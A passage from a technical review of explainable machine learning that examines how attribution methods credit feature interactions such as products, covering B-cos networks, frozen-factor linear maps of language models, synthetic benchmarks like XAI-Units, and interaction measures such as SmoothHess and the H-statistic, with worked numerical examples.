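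Neural Additive Experts also report a range for each contribution, from the lowest to the highest expert output at the feature's current value. In the one-sided solution, the range for x1 = 3 runs from −15 to 15, which shows that the contribution depends on other features. The range for x2 is only 0, even though changing x2 changes the output. A separate plot of how two features influence each other's gates can reveal the effect of x2 that its range misses.

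The experiments show that these networks learn interactions that additive networks miss. One target was 2·sin(πx1)·cos(πx2) + ½x1² + ½x2² plus noise, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The typical prediction error was 0.13, compared with 1.01 for an additive network. The first term has a standard deviation of 1 and averages to zero over either feature, so no additive function could have an error much below 1.01. These errors are good evidence about the outputs, but they do not test the credits, for which the target function does not determine unique correct values.

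Xiong and colleagues also measure how much the contributions depend on context. They calculate the share of the variance in each feature's contribution that the feature's own value explains, and average this share over the features. On California house prices, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 increased the share from 0.52 to 1.00, which corresponds to an additive model, but also increased the prediction error from 0.451 to 0.582. At the penalty they recommend, the share was 0.56, so a feature's value alone is often a poor predictor of its contribution.

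### Coefficients from alignment

B-cos networks try to make the coefficients meaningful by limiting how a network can produce a large output. Each unit has a weight vector ŵ of length 1 and measures the cosine of the angle between ŵ and its input x. Its output is ‖x‖·|cos|^B, with the sign of the cosine. For B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. A larger B reduces the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. Since ‖x‖·cos = ŵ·x, the output can be rewritten as

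|cos|^(B−1)·ŵ·x,

which has the form w(x)·x. A stack of such layers has this form too, with the product of the layers' coefficient matrices as its coefficients.

*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) extends the design to graph networks, which process data such as molecules by summing information from neighbouring nodes. Summing preserves the linear form, so a single backward pass gives the exact contribution of every feature of every node to the output.

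A pure B-cos network cannot compute the product of two inputs. Doubling the inputs leaves all the angles unchanged and doubles the output, so the network has degree 1, whereas the product would quadruple. Reversing the signs of all inputs also reverses the sign of the output, but 3·2 and (−3)·(−2) are both 6. Extra features can remove both restrictions. In an experiment with images, Groß and colleagues give each node its brightness s and also 1 − s, which add up to 1 and so provide the network with a constant. They consider the design suitable for classification and leave predicting quantities to future work.

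A unit's coefficients can differ from its slopes even when it has degree 1. For example, a single unit with B = 2 and equal weights for two features outputs 3.47 at (3,2), where its coefficients are (0.69, 0.69) and its slopes are (0.59, 0.85). Both lists reproduce the output exactly. Someone reading the coefficients might conclude that the unit is equally sensitive to the two features, but it responds about 45% more strongly to x2.

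Groß and colleagues distinguish their claim of faithfulness from their experiments, which measure what they call plausibility, or how well the nodes with the largest contributions match the nodes known to determine the label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.84, 0.96 and 0.91 on three benchmarks, compared with 0.54, 0.83 and 0.63 for integrated gradients on a conventional network. The design lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, on two chemistry data sets, from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73.

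Groß and colleagues write that faithfulness is "established by construction" because the contributions sum exactly to the prediction. That sum guarantees only that the explanation reproduces the output. They acknowledge that ReLU networks allow a similar rewriting, and they base their stronger interpretation on alignment, since a unit can be highly active only if its input resembles its weights. Alignment is a good reason to expect readable coefficients, but in the single-unit example the coefficients differed from the slopes even though alignment was nearly perfect, with a cosine of 0.98.

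A network could solve one of the benchmarks without any interaction between features. The label of a molecule depends on which halogen it contains and on where the two halogen atoms sit on a benzene ring. A network needs both facts to identify all nine classes, but it could score each class by adding a number for the halogen to a number for the position. The high overlap therefore shows that the contributions pick out the right atoms, but it is no evidence that they describe a multiplication correctly.

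### Freezing factors in a language model

Golden put existing language models into the form w(x)·x without changing their weights or outputs. A language model represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and uses all the embeddings to compute a vector that determines the next token. Many of the steps are matrix multiplications, which are linear. In the others, the model multiplies a signal by a factor that also depends on the input. Golden holds this factor, called a frozen factor, at its value for the current input, which makes the step linear.

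| Step | Formula | Frozen factor | Live factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which rescales a vector | x / √var(x) | 1 / √var(x) | x |
| Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU | x·sigmoid(x) | sigmoid(x) | x |
| Gated unit (SwiGLU) | Swish(Wx) ⊙ (Zx) | Swish(Wx) | Zx |
| Attention | softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V | the softmax weights | V |

In the last row, Q, K and V are linear functions of the embeddings. Softmax turns the attention scores into weights, and V contains the information that each token receives from the others. Researchers who build attribution graphs, which trace a prediction through a model's components, also freeze the attention weights.

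The linear layers in these models have no biases, so once the factors are frozen, the model reduces to one matrix per token. Multiplying each embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the output. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. Golden computes the matrices with ordinary differentiation software, set to treat the frozen factors as constants, and calls the result the detached Jacobian. This takes about ten seconds for an eight-token prompt.

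For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the map reproduced the output vectors of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with a relative error of around 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. The later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), reports an error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. If the map is algebraically exact and the only error comes from rounding, the error should shrink as precision increases, so these results are strong evidence that Golden found every nonlinear step and that the software froze the intended factors.

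The ordinary Jacobian, which contains the true slopes, did not come close to reproducing the output. Golden attributes this to the model not having degree 1, in line with Euler's theorem. Normalisation is a clear example, because doubling a vector also doubles the square root of its variance and so leaves the normalised vector unchanged. The step therefore has degree 0, and multiplying its true slopes by the input gives zero. The frozen version gives the correct output, but it wrongly predicts that doubling the input would double the result.

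The map is valid only for the prompt at which Golden computed it. Golden writes that the detached Jacobian would be "extremely different" a short distance away in embedding space, but that this may matter little because real prompts never fall between tokens. However, replacing one token with another also changes the input, and the change is usually not small. The gates, normalisation and attention weights can all change, so the old map does not predict the new output. The matrix for "Marin" also does not describe the effect of that word alone, because its frozen factors depend on the rest of the prompt.

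### Freezing the other factor

A short derivation that is not in Golden's papers shows that the matrices also depend on which factors one freezes. A gated unit computes Swish(a)·b, where a = w·x and b = z·x are linear functions of its input x. Golden freezes Swish(a) and lets b vary with x, which gives the coefficients Swish(a)·z. Since Swish(a) = a·sigmoid(a), one can instead freeze b and sigmoid(a) and let a vary, which gives the coefficients b·sigmoid(a)·w. Both sets of coefficients reproduce the unit's output exactly.

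In the simplest case a is x1 and b is x2, and the unit outputs 5.72 at (3,2).

| Frozen factor | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Coefficients times features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish(x1) | 0 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| sigmoid(x1) and x2 | 1.91 | 0 | 5.72 |
| none (true slopes) | 2.18 | 2.86 | 12.24 |

Golden's choice gives all the credit to x2, and the alternative gives it all to x1. A language model has thousands of gated units in each layer, and one can choose separately for each unit or mix the two choices in any proportion. Every combination reproduces the model's output up to rounding, but different combinations generally give different matrices.

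Golden analyzes the matrices with singular value decomposition, which breaks each matrix into pairs of directions, one for the input and one for the output, and ranks the pairs by strength. For the bridge prompt, the strongest input directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the strongest output directions correspond to possible next words such as "most" and "first". A few pairs dominate each matrix, so Golden concludes that the models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces.

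These findings describe the matrices from one choice of frozen factors and may not hold for another, even though the reconstruction is accurate. For a single embedding x and output y, the matrix y·xᵀ/‖x‖² also reproduces the output perfectly, but it has only one pair of directions, whatever the model does. Repeating the decomposition with the other factor frozen would show which findings depend on the choice.

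The detached Jacobian is more informative than that trivial matrix because its entries combine the model's weights with the actual values of its gates. It correctly describes how information in the live factors reaches the output when everything else is held fixed. This supports part of the construction claim, but the detached Jacobian doesn't describe how the input determines the gates and attention weights, which is half of the operation in a product. The support comes from Golden's step-by-step derivation, not from the small error, because the trivial matrix's error is just as small.

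Golden also used an intervention as validation. It took the matrices that a middle layer produces for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplied the embeddings of an unrelated prompt by them, and mixed the result into the same layer's output. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and similar interventions worked on a Llama and a Gemma model. The matrices evidently carry the concept in a form that later layers can use.

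But these are three pilot examples, and they may have a simpler explanation. If one output direction dominates a matrix, multiplying almost any prompt by it mostly adds a multiple of that direction. Researchers often steer models by adding a fixed vector, which has much the same effect. Comparing the matrix with such a vector, and with matrices from other choices of frozen factors, would show whether the matrix's details contribute anything.

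Golden proposes computing the maps for many prompts, which would give a reader more information than a single map. In the gated unit, the coefficient of x2 rises from 2.86 to 3.93 when x1 moves from 3 to 4, and this change reflects the multiplication. But coefficients can also vary without an interaction. If one explains the additive function x1 + x2 with the recipe f(x)·x/‖x‖², each feature's coefficient depends on both features. The mixed difference of the outputs is a safer guide, because it is zero for the sum and nonzero for the gated unit however one chooses the coefficients.

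## Tests on functions written by hand

Different coefficients can reproduce the same output, so testing an explanation requires another way to judge which are right. Researchers who write the model themselves can check the coefficients against its formula.

A model trained on data from a known formula makes a weaker test than a function written by hand. If a network is trained on examples of x1·x2 and an attribution method gives x2 almost no credit, the method may have failed, or the network may have learned something other than the product. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, call this kind of test a controlled data check, because it compares an explanation with how a good model ought to solve the task. They call the other kind a white box check. It compares the explanation with how the model actually works, so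 poor training cannot be the reason for a mismatch.

### A feature that switches a weight

According to its *Quickstart* guide, the XAI-Units benchmark, released in 2025, pairs each synthetic data set with a network whose weights the developers set explicitly instead of training them. Each pair isolates one kind of behaviour, as a unit test does in software engineering.

The benchmark's image experiments had no such network, so their scores can be misleading. The developers trained networks to recognise shapes and measured how much of the attribution fell inside the shape. For a convolutional network explained with integrated gradients, the share was 95% when the backgrounds were balanced, but 53% when the background helped to predict the shape. The second network had learned to use the background, so its explanation may be correct despite the lower score.

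In the interaction test, a binary feature c determines the weight of a continuous feature x. The weight is w1 if c is 0 and w2 if c is 1, so together they contribute

w1·x + (w2 − w1)·c·x,

an additive term plus a product. In XAI-Units' *datagenerator.interacting_features*, c can also have a term of its own. The network, which XAI-Units' *model.interaction_features* describes, consists of linear layers and ReLU units, so it never multiplies c by x directly.

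The developers ran seven attribution methods on 1,000 inputs with ten features and repeated the experiment five times with different random models. They then did the same with trained networks that had three hidden layers of 100 units. The table gives the mean squared difference between the attributions and the benchmark's reference answer.

| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
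| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME, lasso fit | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| LIME, linear fit | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 |

No method had an error above 0.005 on a hand-built additive model. The errors on the hand-built network must therefore come from the interaction or from the way the benchmark scores it. The ranking of these errors is uncertain because the nonzero ones varied between trials by nearly as much as their averages.

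Tests with known answers can also expose faulty software. In another test, DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a hand-built network where the developers expected almost none. They traced the error to the Captum software library, which applied a normalisation step to the wrong quantity. Correcting this step reduced the error to zero. With only a trained network, it would have been much harder to tell a software error from a property of the model.

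### How the benchmark assigns joint credit

The reference answer for the interaction test uses zero as the reference value of both features:

- x receives f(x, c) − f(0, c)
- c receives f(0, c) − f(0, 0)

When x is 0, the product is 0 too, so c receives only its own term, if it has one, and x receives all the credit for the product. This is the attribution for the order in which c switches before x. Shapley values average over both orders, so they give half of the product to c.

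For example, let w1 = 1, w2 = 3, x = 2 and c = 1, with no separate term for c. The output is 6, and the reference answer is 6 for x and 0 for c. The Shapley values are 4 for x and 2 for c, which gives a mean squared error of 4. This split counts as an error because it breaks a rule that the benchmark's developers chose, not because anything in the function makes it wrong.

The rule could account for all of the error in Shapley sampling. By default, the weights in XAI-Units lie between −1 and 1, and c is 0 half of the time. Exact Shapley values have an expected error of 1/12, or about 0.083, if the weights are evenly spread, the continuous features have variance 1, and every feature belongs to an interacting pair. The measured error of Shapley sampling was 0.073. KernelSHAP estimates the same values by a different procedure, so its larger error of 0.128 probably comes from imprecise estimates.

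Other tests in the same benchmark divide joint effects differently. In the cancellation test, a binary feature cancels a continuous feature's contribution, and the reference answer switches the continuous feature first. When all the conditions of a logical "and" are true, they share the credit equally. The errors below are for hand-built networks.

| Test | Reference answer for the joint effect | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling |
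|---|---|---|---|
| Switched weight | All to the continuous feature | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| Cancellation | Full effect to the continuous feature, its loss to the binary one | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| Logical "and" | Equal shares | 0.000 | 0.010 |

The first two tests can contain the same function. If w2 = 0, the switched weight also cancels x when c = 1. Suppose w1·x = 3 and c = 1, so the output is 0. The interaction test's rule gives 0 to both features, while the cancellation test's rule gives 3 to x and −3 to c. The Shapley values, 1.5 for x and −1.5 for c, are halfway between the two results.

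The developers observe that gradient-based methods assign zero to both features in the cancellation test because the hidden units involved have zero slope. They treat this as a weakness, but zero for both would be correct under the rule of their interaction test.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* describes another benchmark, XAI-Bench, which scores explanations by several standards. One is how closely they match the true Shapley values, so the most accurate estimate of those values scores best on it by definition.

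### Networks that agree on all the data

The benchmark's reference answer does not fully explain why integrated gradients had no error in the interaction test. For an exact product with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients splits the credit equally among the features, as Shapley values do. It can match the reference answer only if the hand-built network differs from the exact product for some inputs.

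The difference lies at values of c between 0 and 1, which never occur in the data but are on the path of integrated gradients. The table shows three functions that all return 0 when c is 0 and x when c is 1, for x between −10 and 10. The attributions are for x = 3 and c = 1. The second and third functions illustrate the effect and may not match the benchmark's network.

| Function | Output at x = 3, c = ½ | Integrated gradients: x | Integrated gradients: c |
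|---|---|---|---|
| c·x | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(x + 10c) − ReLU(x − 10c) − 10c | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ReLU(x − 10(1 − c)) − ReLU(−x − 10(1 − c)) | 0 | 0.69 | 2.31 |

The Shapley values are 1.5 and 1.5 in every row, because their calculation uses only c = 0 and c = 1. Integrated gradients correctly describes how each function behaves along the path, but the credit it gives depends on how the developer implemented the switch. Only the second function would get a perfect score in the interaction test.

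The results on trained networks fit this account. Training gives the networks a different wiring, and the errors of the three gradient-based methods rose from zero to between 0.084 and 0.124, which erased their advantage. The error of Shapley sampling barely changed. Part of the rise may be due to the trained networks' imperfect predictions of the output.

### Comparing the sum with the joint effect

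Carmichael and Scheirer avoid choosing a division of the joint effect. Their models are sums of known terms, each of which uses one or more features, and their algorithm, MatchEffects, works out which parts of an explanation to compare with which terms:

1. List the terms of the model and the terms of the explanation.
2. Link a model term to an explanation term whenever they share a feature.
3. Within each group of linked terms, compare the sum of the explanation's numbers with the sum of the model's contributions.

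If a group contains exactly the same terms on both sides, the algorithm compares them one by one.

For x1·x2 + x3 at (3,2,4), MatchEffects compares the combined attribution of x1 and x2 with 6, and the attribution of x3 with 4. For x1·x2 + x2·x3, all three features are in one group, so MatchEffects checks only their total attribution.

The methods report different quantities, so Carmichael and Scheirer convert them before comparing. They multiply LIME's slopes by the feature values and add the mean of the true contribution back to SHAP values. In the earlier example with means (4,1), the SHAP values of the product sum to 2, and adding the mean output of 4 gives the correct 6.

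The main experiment used 2,000 randomly generated formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, some of which had no effect. The interactions involved two or three features, and many of them were products or quotients. The features were independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. Carmichael and Scheirer tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods:

- Partial dependence reports the average output at each value of a feature.
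- MAPLE fits a local linear model, with a random forest choosing how to weight the data.
- SHAPR is a version of SHAP that takes account of dependence between features.

The errors of all five methods grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP came closest to the true contributions. It was also the most accurate on models fitted to data on house prices, reoffending, credit and handwritten digits. Each of these models was a sum of known parts, and the error was the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions point in the same direction. SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on the first three data sets and 0.049 on the digits, while the other methods' errors ranged from 0.062 to 0.962.

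SHAP leads largely because of the scoring rule. SHAP is complete and linear, and it assigns zero to features that a term does not use. Within each group, exact SHAP values therefore sum to the group's true contribution minus its mean. Once the mean is added back, the error is zero for any interaction. The errors Carmichael and Scheirer measured for SHAP must therefore come from estimation. They used KernelSHAP, which approximates SHAP values when there are many features, and replaced the background data with 100 cluster centres.

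One of their formulas, x1 + exp(x4) + log(x1·x4) + x4/x1, shows how estimation can fail. SHAP's error grew rapidly as one of the features approached zero. If x1 is evenly spread over a range that reaches zero, x4/x1 has no finite mean, so the correction depends heavily on which inputs are in the sample.

SHAPR did much worse than SHAP on the synthetic models, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. The features were independent, so the two methods should agree in theory, and the gap is further evidence of estimation error. On real data with correlated features, SHAPR can also be marked wrong because it deliberately credits a feature for the information it carries about other features, which can move credit from one group to another.

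MatchEffects penalises LIME's slopes for failing as contributions, even when they are correct as slopes. Multiplying them by the feature values counts the product twice, as gradient times input does. The error of partial dependence is more serious. When two independent features both have mean 0, as in much of this experiment, their product averages out, so partial dependence attributes none of its effect to either feature.

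The averages also cover different sets of formulas. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, partial dependence for 82%, MAPLE for 80%, SHAPR for 40% and LIME for 39%. LIME appeared to improve as the number of features grew, because among the larger formulas it succeeded only on simple ones. It would be fairer to compare the methods only on formulas that all of them could explain.

Carmichael and Scheirer point out that MatchEffects always gives a perfect score to an explanation that assigns the whole output to one group containing every feature. They therefore add a second measure, MaIoU, which averages the overlap between linked terms. The overlap of two terms is the number of features they share divided by the number of features that appear in at least one of them. For x1·x2 + x3, an explanation with one number per feature scores 0.75, and an explanation with a single number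 for all three features scores 0.5. MaIoU ignores the values of these numbers, so it cannot distinguish a good division of credit from a bad one.

### One product under several rules

The table shows scores for five explanations of x1·x2 at (3,2), with (0,0) as the reference point. The middle columns give each explanation's mean squared error against three reference answers. The answer (6,0) follows the rule of the interaction test with x2 as the switch, (0,6) follows it with x1 as the switch, and (3,3) is the Shapley standard. The last column gives the error of the sum, as in MatchEffects.

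| Explanation | Attributions | Against (6,0) | Against (0,6) | Against (3,3) | Error of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values | (3,3) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 switches first | (6,0) | 0 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| x1 switches first | (0,6) | 36 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | (6,6) | 18 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| No credit | (0,0) | 18 | 18 | 9 | 6 |

The ranking of attributions depends on the scoring method. Measured against (6,0), gradient times input does better than the attribution (0,6), with an error of 18 versus 36. If only the sum counts, (0,6) is perfect and gradient times input is off by the entire output. Swapping the roles of the two features reverses the order of (6,0) and (0,6), although the product is symmetric in them. The interaction test avoids this problem because one of its features is binary and the developers chose it as the switch, but for a product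 of two continuous features that choice would be arbitrary.

Scoring the sum avoids the arbitrary choice but discards most of the information. The attributions (3,3), (6,0) and even (100, −94) would all get a perfect score. For a model that consists of a single product, this method tests only the output claim, that the attributions add up to the output. If the model has several separate groups, it also tests whether each group receives the right total.

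### Why faithfulness criteria disagree

Criteria that work without a known formula can conflict in the same way. Shanklin and colleagues split each criterion into three choices: what claim it takes the explanation to make, which comparisons test that claim, and how it combines the results into one score. They apply this scheme to eight published criteria, including the following three.

- Infidelity, as before, is the mean squared error of the numbers as predictions of how perturbations change the output.
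- Comprehensiveness takes the highest-ranked features as the ones on which the output depends. It removes them, and a larger fall in the output is better.
- Sufficiency takes the highest-ranked features as enough to support the output. It keeps only them, and a smaller fall is better.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a function of four binary features that returns 20 when all are 1. They evaluate three lists of attributions on three criteria. They calculate infidelity by removing one feature at a time, and they calculate the other two criteria from the two highest-ranked features.

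| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each list wins under one criterion. No measurement error is involved, since every entry is exact.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two sets of features in opposite orders only if the model contains an interaction. In an additive model, removing a set of features lowers the output by the same amount that the set contributes when kept alone, so the set that is best on one criterion is also best on the other. In the product x1·x2, removing x1 brings the output to 0, which is ideal for comprehensiveness, but keeping only x1 also brings it to 0, which is the worst result for sufficiency.

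The choice matters when a lender must give a fixed number of reasons for refusing credit. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. A late payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley value of each interacting factor is 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the late payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit history alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor.

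Extending the calculation to pairs of reasons gives three different rankings.

| Reasons named | Sum of Shapley values | Fall if both are corrected | Rise if only these two are adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Credit history, late payment | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The middle column corresponds to comprehensiveness and the last column to sufficiency. The Shapley total is the average of the two. An applicant who can correct two problems would gain most from the notice in the last row, which ranks second by Shapley values and last by sufficiency.

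Ranking factors by their individual effects isn't a general solution. It would select the credit history and the credit use, but correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4. Shanklin and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a penalty applies if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, correcting only one changes nothing, so each has an individual effect of zero. They conclude that the criterion has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation, and they leave open how a lender should treat joint effects.

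Aggregation alone can also reverse a ranking. In Carmichael and Scheirer's synthetic experiment, LIME and MAPLE swapped places in the ranking when the error measure changed from cosine distance, which depends only on the direction of a list of numbers, to Euclidean distance, which also depends on the size of the numbers.

### A procedure for a fair test

A benchmark for products can avoid these problems if its developers make the following decisions before they score anything.

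1. State the claim. It should be specific enough to calculate, such as "setting this feature to its reference value lowers the output by this number".
2. Fix the reference point, and express every explanation relative to it. Compare slopes with slopes, not with contributions.
3. State the rule for joint credit. If the claim does not determine one, score only the sum for the interacting features.
4. Choose the error measure, and run every method on the same models. Include an additive model as a control and a second network that agrees with the first on all the data but has different wiring.

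Under the claim in step 1, the correct answer for x1·x2 at (3,2) with reference point (0,0) is (6,6), so gradient times input is right and the Shapley values are wrong. If the claim is instead that raising a feature alone from zero raises the output by the stated number, the correct answer is (0,0).

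## Tests on networks trained on known functions

A network trained on examples of a product learns an approximation of it, so an explanation could match either the product or the approximation. The two can have almost equal outputs and still need different explanations. The difference is clearest in a ReLU network, whose output is piecewise linear, while the product curves everywhere.

### How a ReLU network builds a product

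Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, reduces multiplication to squaring:

x1·x2 = ½·((x1 + x2)² − x1² − x2²).

The network then only has to approximate a curve in one variable. On the range from 0 to 1, it starts with the straight line x and subtracts a series of zigzags. The first zigzag, g(x), is a single tooth that rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. Three ReLU units can compute it. Applying g to its own output gives two teeth, applying it again gives four, and so on:

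x² ≈ x − g(x)/4 − g(g(x))/16 − g(g(g(x)))/64 − …

At x = 3/8, the successive approximations are 0.375, 0.1875, 0.15625 and 0.140625, and the last is exactly (3/8)². With m zigzags, the approximation has 2^m straight pieces. It equals x² where the pieces meet and is off by at most 1/4^(m+1) between them, so each additional level of depth cuts the maximum error to a quarter.

To multiply numbers of size up to M, the network first scales them down. With m levels, the error of the product is then at most M²/4^m. For numbers up to 4, this is about 0.016 with five levels and 0.000015 with ten. The number of units grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Yarotsky also proved that if the number of layers is fixed, the network's size must grow at least as fast as a power of the required accuracy.

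A trained network need not arrive at this construction, but its output will also consist of flat pieces. Take M = 4 and m = 3, so that the pieces of each square meet at whole numbers. For positive inputs, the network then equals the product at all whole-number points. Between them, each unit square splits into two triangles, and the network is linear on each:

| Triangle | Network | Slopes for x1 and x2 |
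|---|---|---|
| (3,2), (4,2), (3,3) | 2x1 + 3x2 − 6 | 2 and 3 |
| (4,3), (4,2), (3,3) | 3x1 + 4x2 − 12 | 3 and 4 |

The first formula is the additive function from an earlier section, which matched the product's output and gradient at the single point (3,2). The network computes exactly this function throughout the triangle, so a linear explanation with an intercept makes no error there and correctly shows no interaction.

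The network represents the product through the change in slopes from one piece to the next. When the input crosses the diagonal between the two triangles, both slopes rise by 1. The mixed difference over the four corners of the square is 12 − 8 − 9 + 6 = 1, the same as for the product, but on a small rectangle inside either triangle it is 0. Whether two features interact in a ReLU network can therefore depend on how much they change.

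### Measuring how the slopes change

Because second derivatives are zero inside each piece, methods that rely on them need a smooth approximation of the network. Janizek and colleagues replace every ReLU after training with SoftPlus, log(1 + e^(βx))/β, which approaches the ReLU as β grows. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) instead averages the network's output over random displacements of the input and takes the second derivatives of this average.

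Averaging the second derivatives would give zero. Torop and colleagues extended Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, to prove that the interaction between two features can be estimated from slopes alone. Their method displaces the input at random, multiplies the displacement of x1 by the slope for x2 at the new point, averages these products and divides by the variance of the displacements. For the exact product of x1 and x2, moving x1 by h raises the slope for x2 by h, so the answer is 1. The method measures how the slope for one feature changes with the other, which a single linear explanation leaves out.

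The calculated interaction depends on the size of the displacements. For the network with triangular pieces, at the point (3.2, 2.3), midway between two diagonals, displacements with a standard deviation of 0.1 give an interaction of 0.01 because they rarely reach a diagonal. Standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.5 give 0.83 and 1.00. At a point on a diagonal, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 2.82. The interaction matches the product's coefficient everywhere only when the displacements are large enough to cross several pieces.

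Torop and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network trained on K·x1·x2, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the signs of the features. At the point where the four regions meet, their estimate was close to 2.5, the average of the four coefficients, except at the smallest displacements, where it reflected noise in the network. This average is a fair summary of the neighbourhood, but it is not the coefficient in any of the four regions. With SoftPlus, the estimate passed through 2.5 only briefly as β varied. They attribute this to SoftPlus smoothing each unit separately, which weights the surrounding inputs unevenly.

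Adding the second derivatives to the smoothed gradient also improves predictions of how a network's output changes. On an image classifier, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.013 to 0.001 for changes of size up to 0.25. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for finding groups of interacting image features, uses another smooth substitute for the ReLU because it gave less noisy explanations than SoftPlus. Less noise makes an explanation easier to read, but does not mean that features interact in the smoothed network as they do in the original.

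Integrated Hessians can be applied directly to networks with smooth activation functions. Janizek and colleagues trained such a network on a weighted sum of all ten pairwise products of five features, 10·x1·x2 − 9·x1·x3 + …, and ranked the products by their contribution at each input. The ranking by Integrated Hessians had a correlation of 0.991 with the true ranking, compared with 0.008 for plain second derivatives. This gap probably arises because the two methods measure different quantities. The second derivative of 10·x1·x2 with respect to x1 and x2 is 10 at every input, but the product's contribution changes in size and sign with the features. When averaged over all inputs, the second derivatives ranked the ten products perfectly.

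The correlation for Integrated Hessians fell to 0.313 when maxima and minima of pairs replaced the products. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which appears to count all of max(x1, x2) as interaction, although some of it is the effect of single features. Still, a method that works well on products may not work well on other interactions.

### The true function and the fitted model

Mixed differences need only the model's outputs, so they work on ReLU networks and decision trees without smoothing. In *How do features act in an individual prediction*, Oh (2026) tested several methods of this kind on eight known functions of features between 0 and 1.

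| Function | What interacts |
|---|---|
| x1 + 2·x2 + x3 − x4 | nothing |
| x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4 | one pair |
| the same, with x1 and x3 correlated | one pair |
| 2·x1 − 5·x1·x2 + x3 | one pair |
| 3·x1·x2 − 3·x3·x4 + x5 | two pairs |
| exclusive-or of x1 and x2, plus 0.5·x3 | one pair |
| 10·x1·x2·x3 | three features |
| 4·x1·x2 if x5 is above 0.5, otherwise x1 | three features |

Oh ran each test at two levels. At the first, the methods explained the true function, so any error came from the method. At the second, they explained models that had learned the function from 3,000 slightly noisy examples, so errors could come from the method or the model. The models were a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, which adds up decision trees, each trained to correct the ones before it.

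The table shows how well each method found the interacting pairs. If a function has k such pairs, the score is the share of them that appear in the method's top k. The first three methods rank pairs at each input, and the H-statistic ranks them once for the whole model. TreeSHAP-IQ calculates Shapley interactions exactly for decision trees.

| Model explained | k-SII | TreeSHAP-IQ | Oh's method | H-statistic |
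|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | – | 0.86 | 0.15 |

The lower scores of k-SII on fitted models may not be errors in the explanations. At a single input, the pair term of 5·x3·x4 is 5·(x3 − ½)·(x4 − ½), which is close to zero when either feature is near ½. In the true function, the pair still ranks first because all other pair terms are exactly zero. A fitted model also contains small accidental interactions, and a method that ranks one of these higher may be describing the model correctly. When Oh averaged the scores over many inputs, the first three methods ranked the true pairs first for every function and model. For products, the values of k-SII also correlated with the true pair terms at between 0.96 and 0.98 on all three fitted models.

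Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic has a different problem. It averages the output over all other features, then measures the share of the variation in two features' joint effect that remains after subtracting their separate effects. For 5·x3·x4 this share is only 1/7, because most of the variation comes from each feature multiplying the other's average. Two features that are irrelevant in the true function may have a tiny joint effect in a trained network. If half of that effect's variation is interaction, their share is ½ and they outrank the true pair. This is a likely reason for the fall to 0.15. If so, the network learned the product well and the statistic magnified the network's noise. A benchmark that used only the true functions would not have revealed the problem.

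### Two mechanisms with the same interaction value

A correct interaction value may not show how the features act together. Oh compares two functions of two features, x1 and x2, each equally likely to be high (above ½) or low (below ½). The "or" function returns 1 if at least one feature is high, and the "and" function returns 1 only if both are. The input for "or" has both features high, while the input for "and" has x1 high and x2 low.

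| Average output | "Or", both high | "And", only x1 high |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature known | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Only x1 known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only x2 known | 1 | 0 |
| Both known | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed difference | −0.25 | −0.25 |

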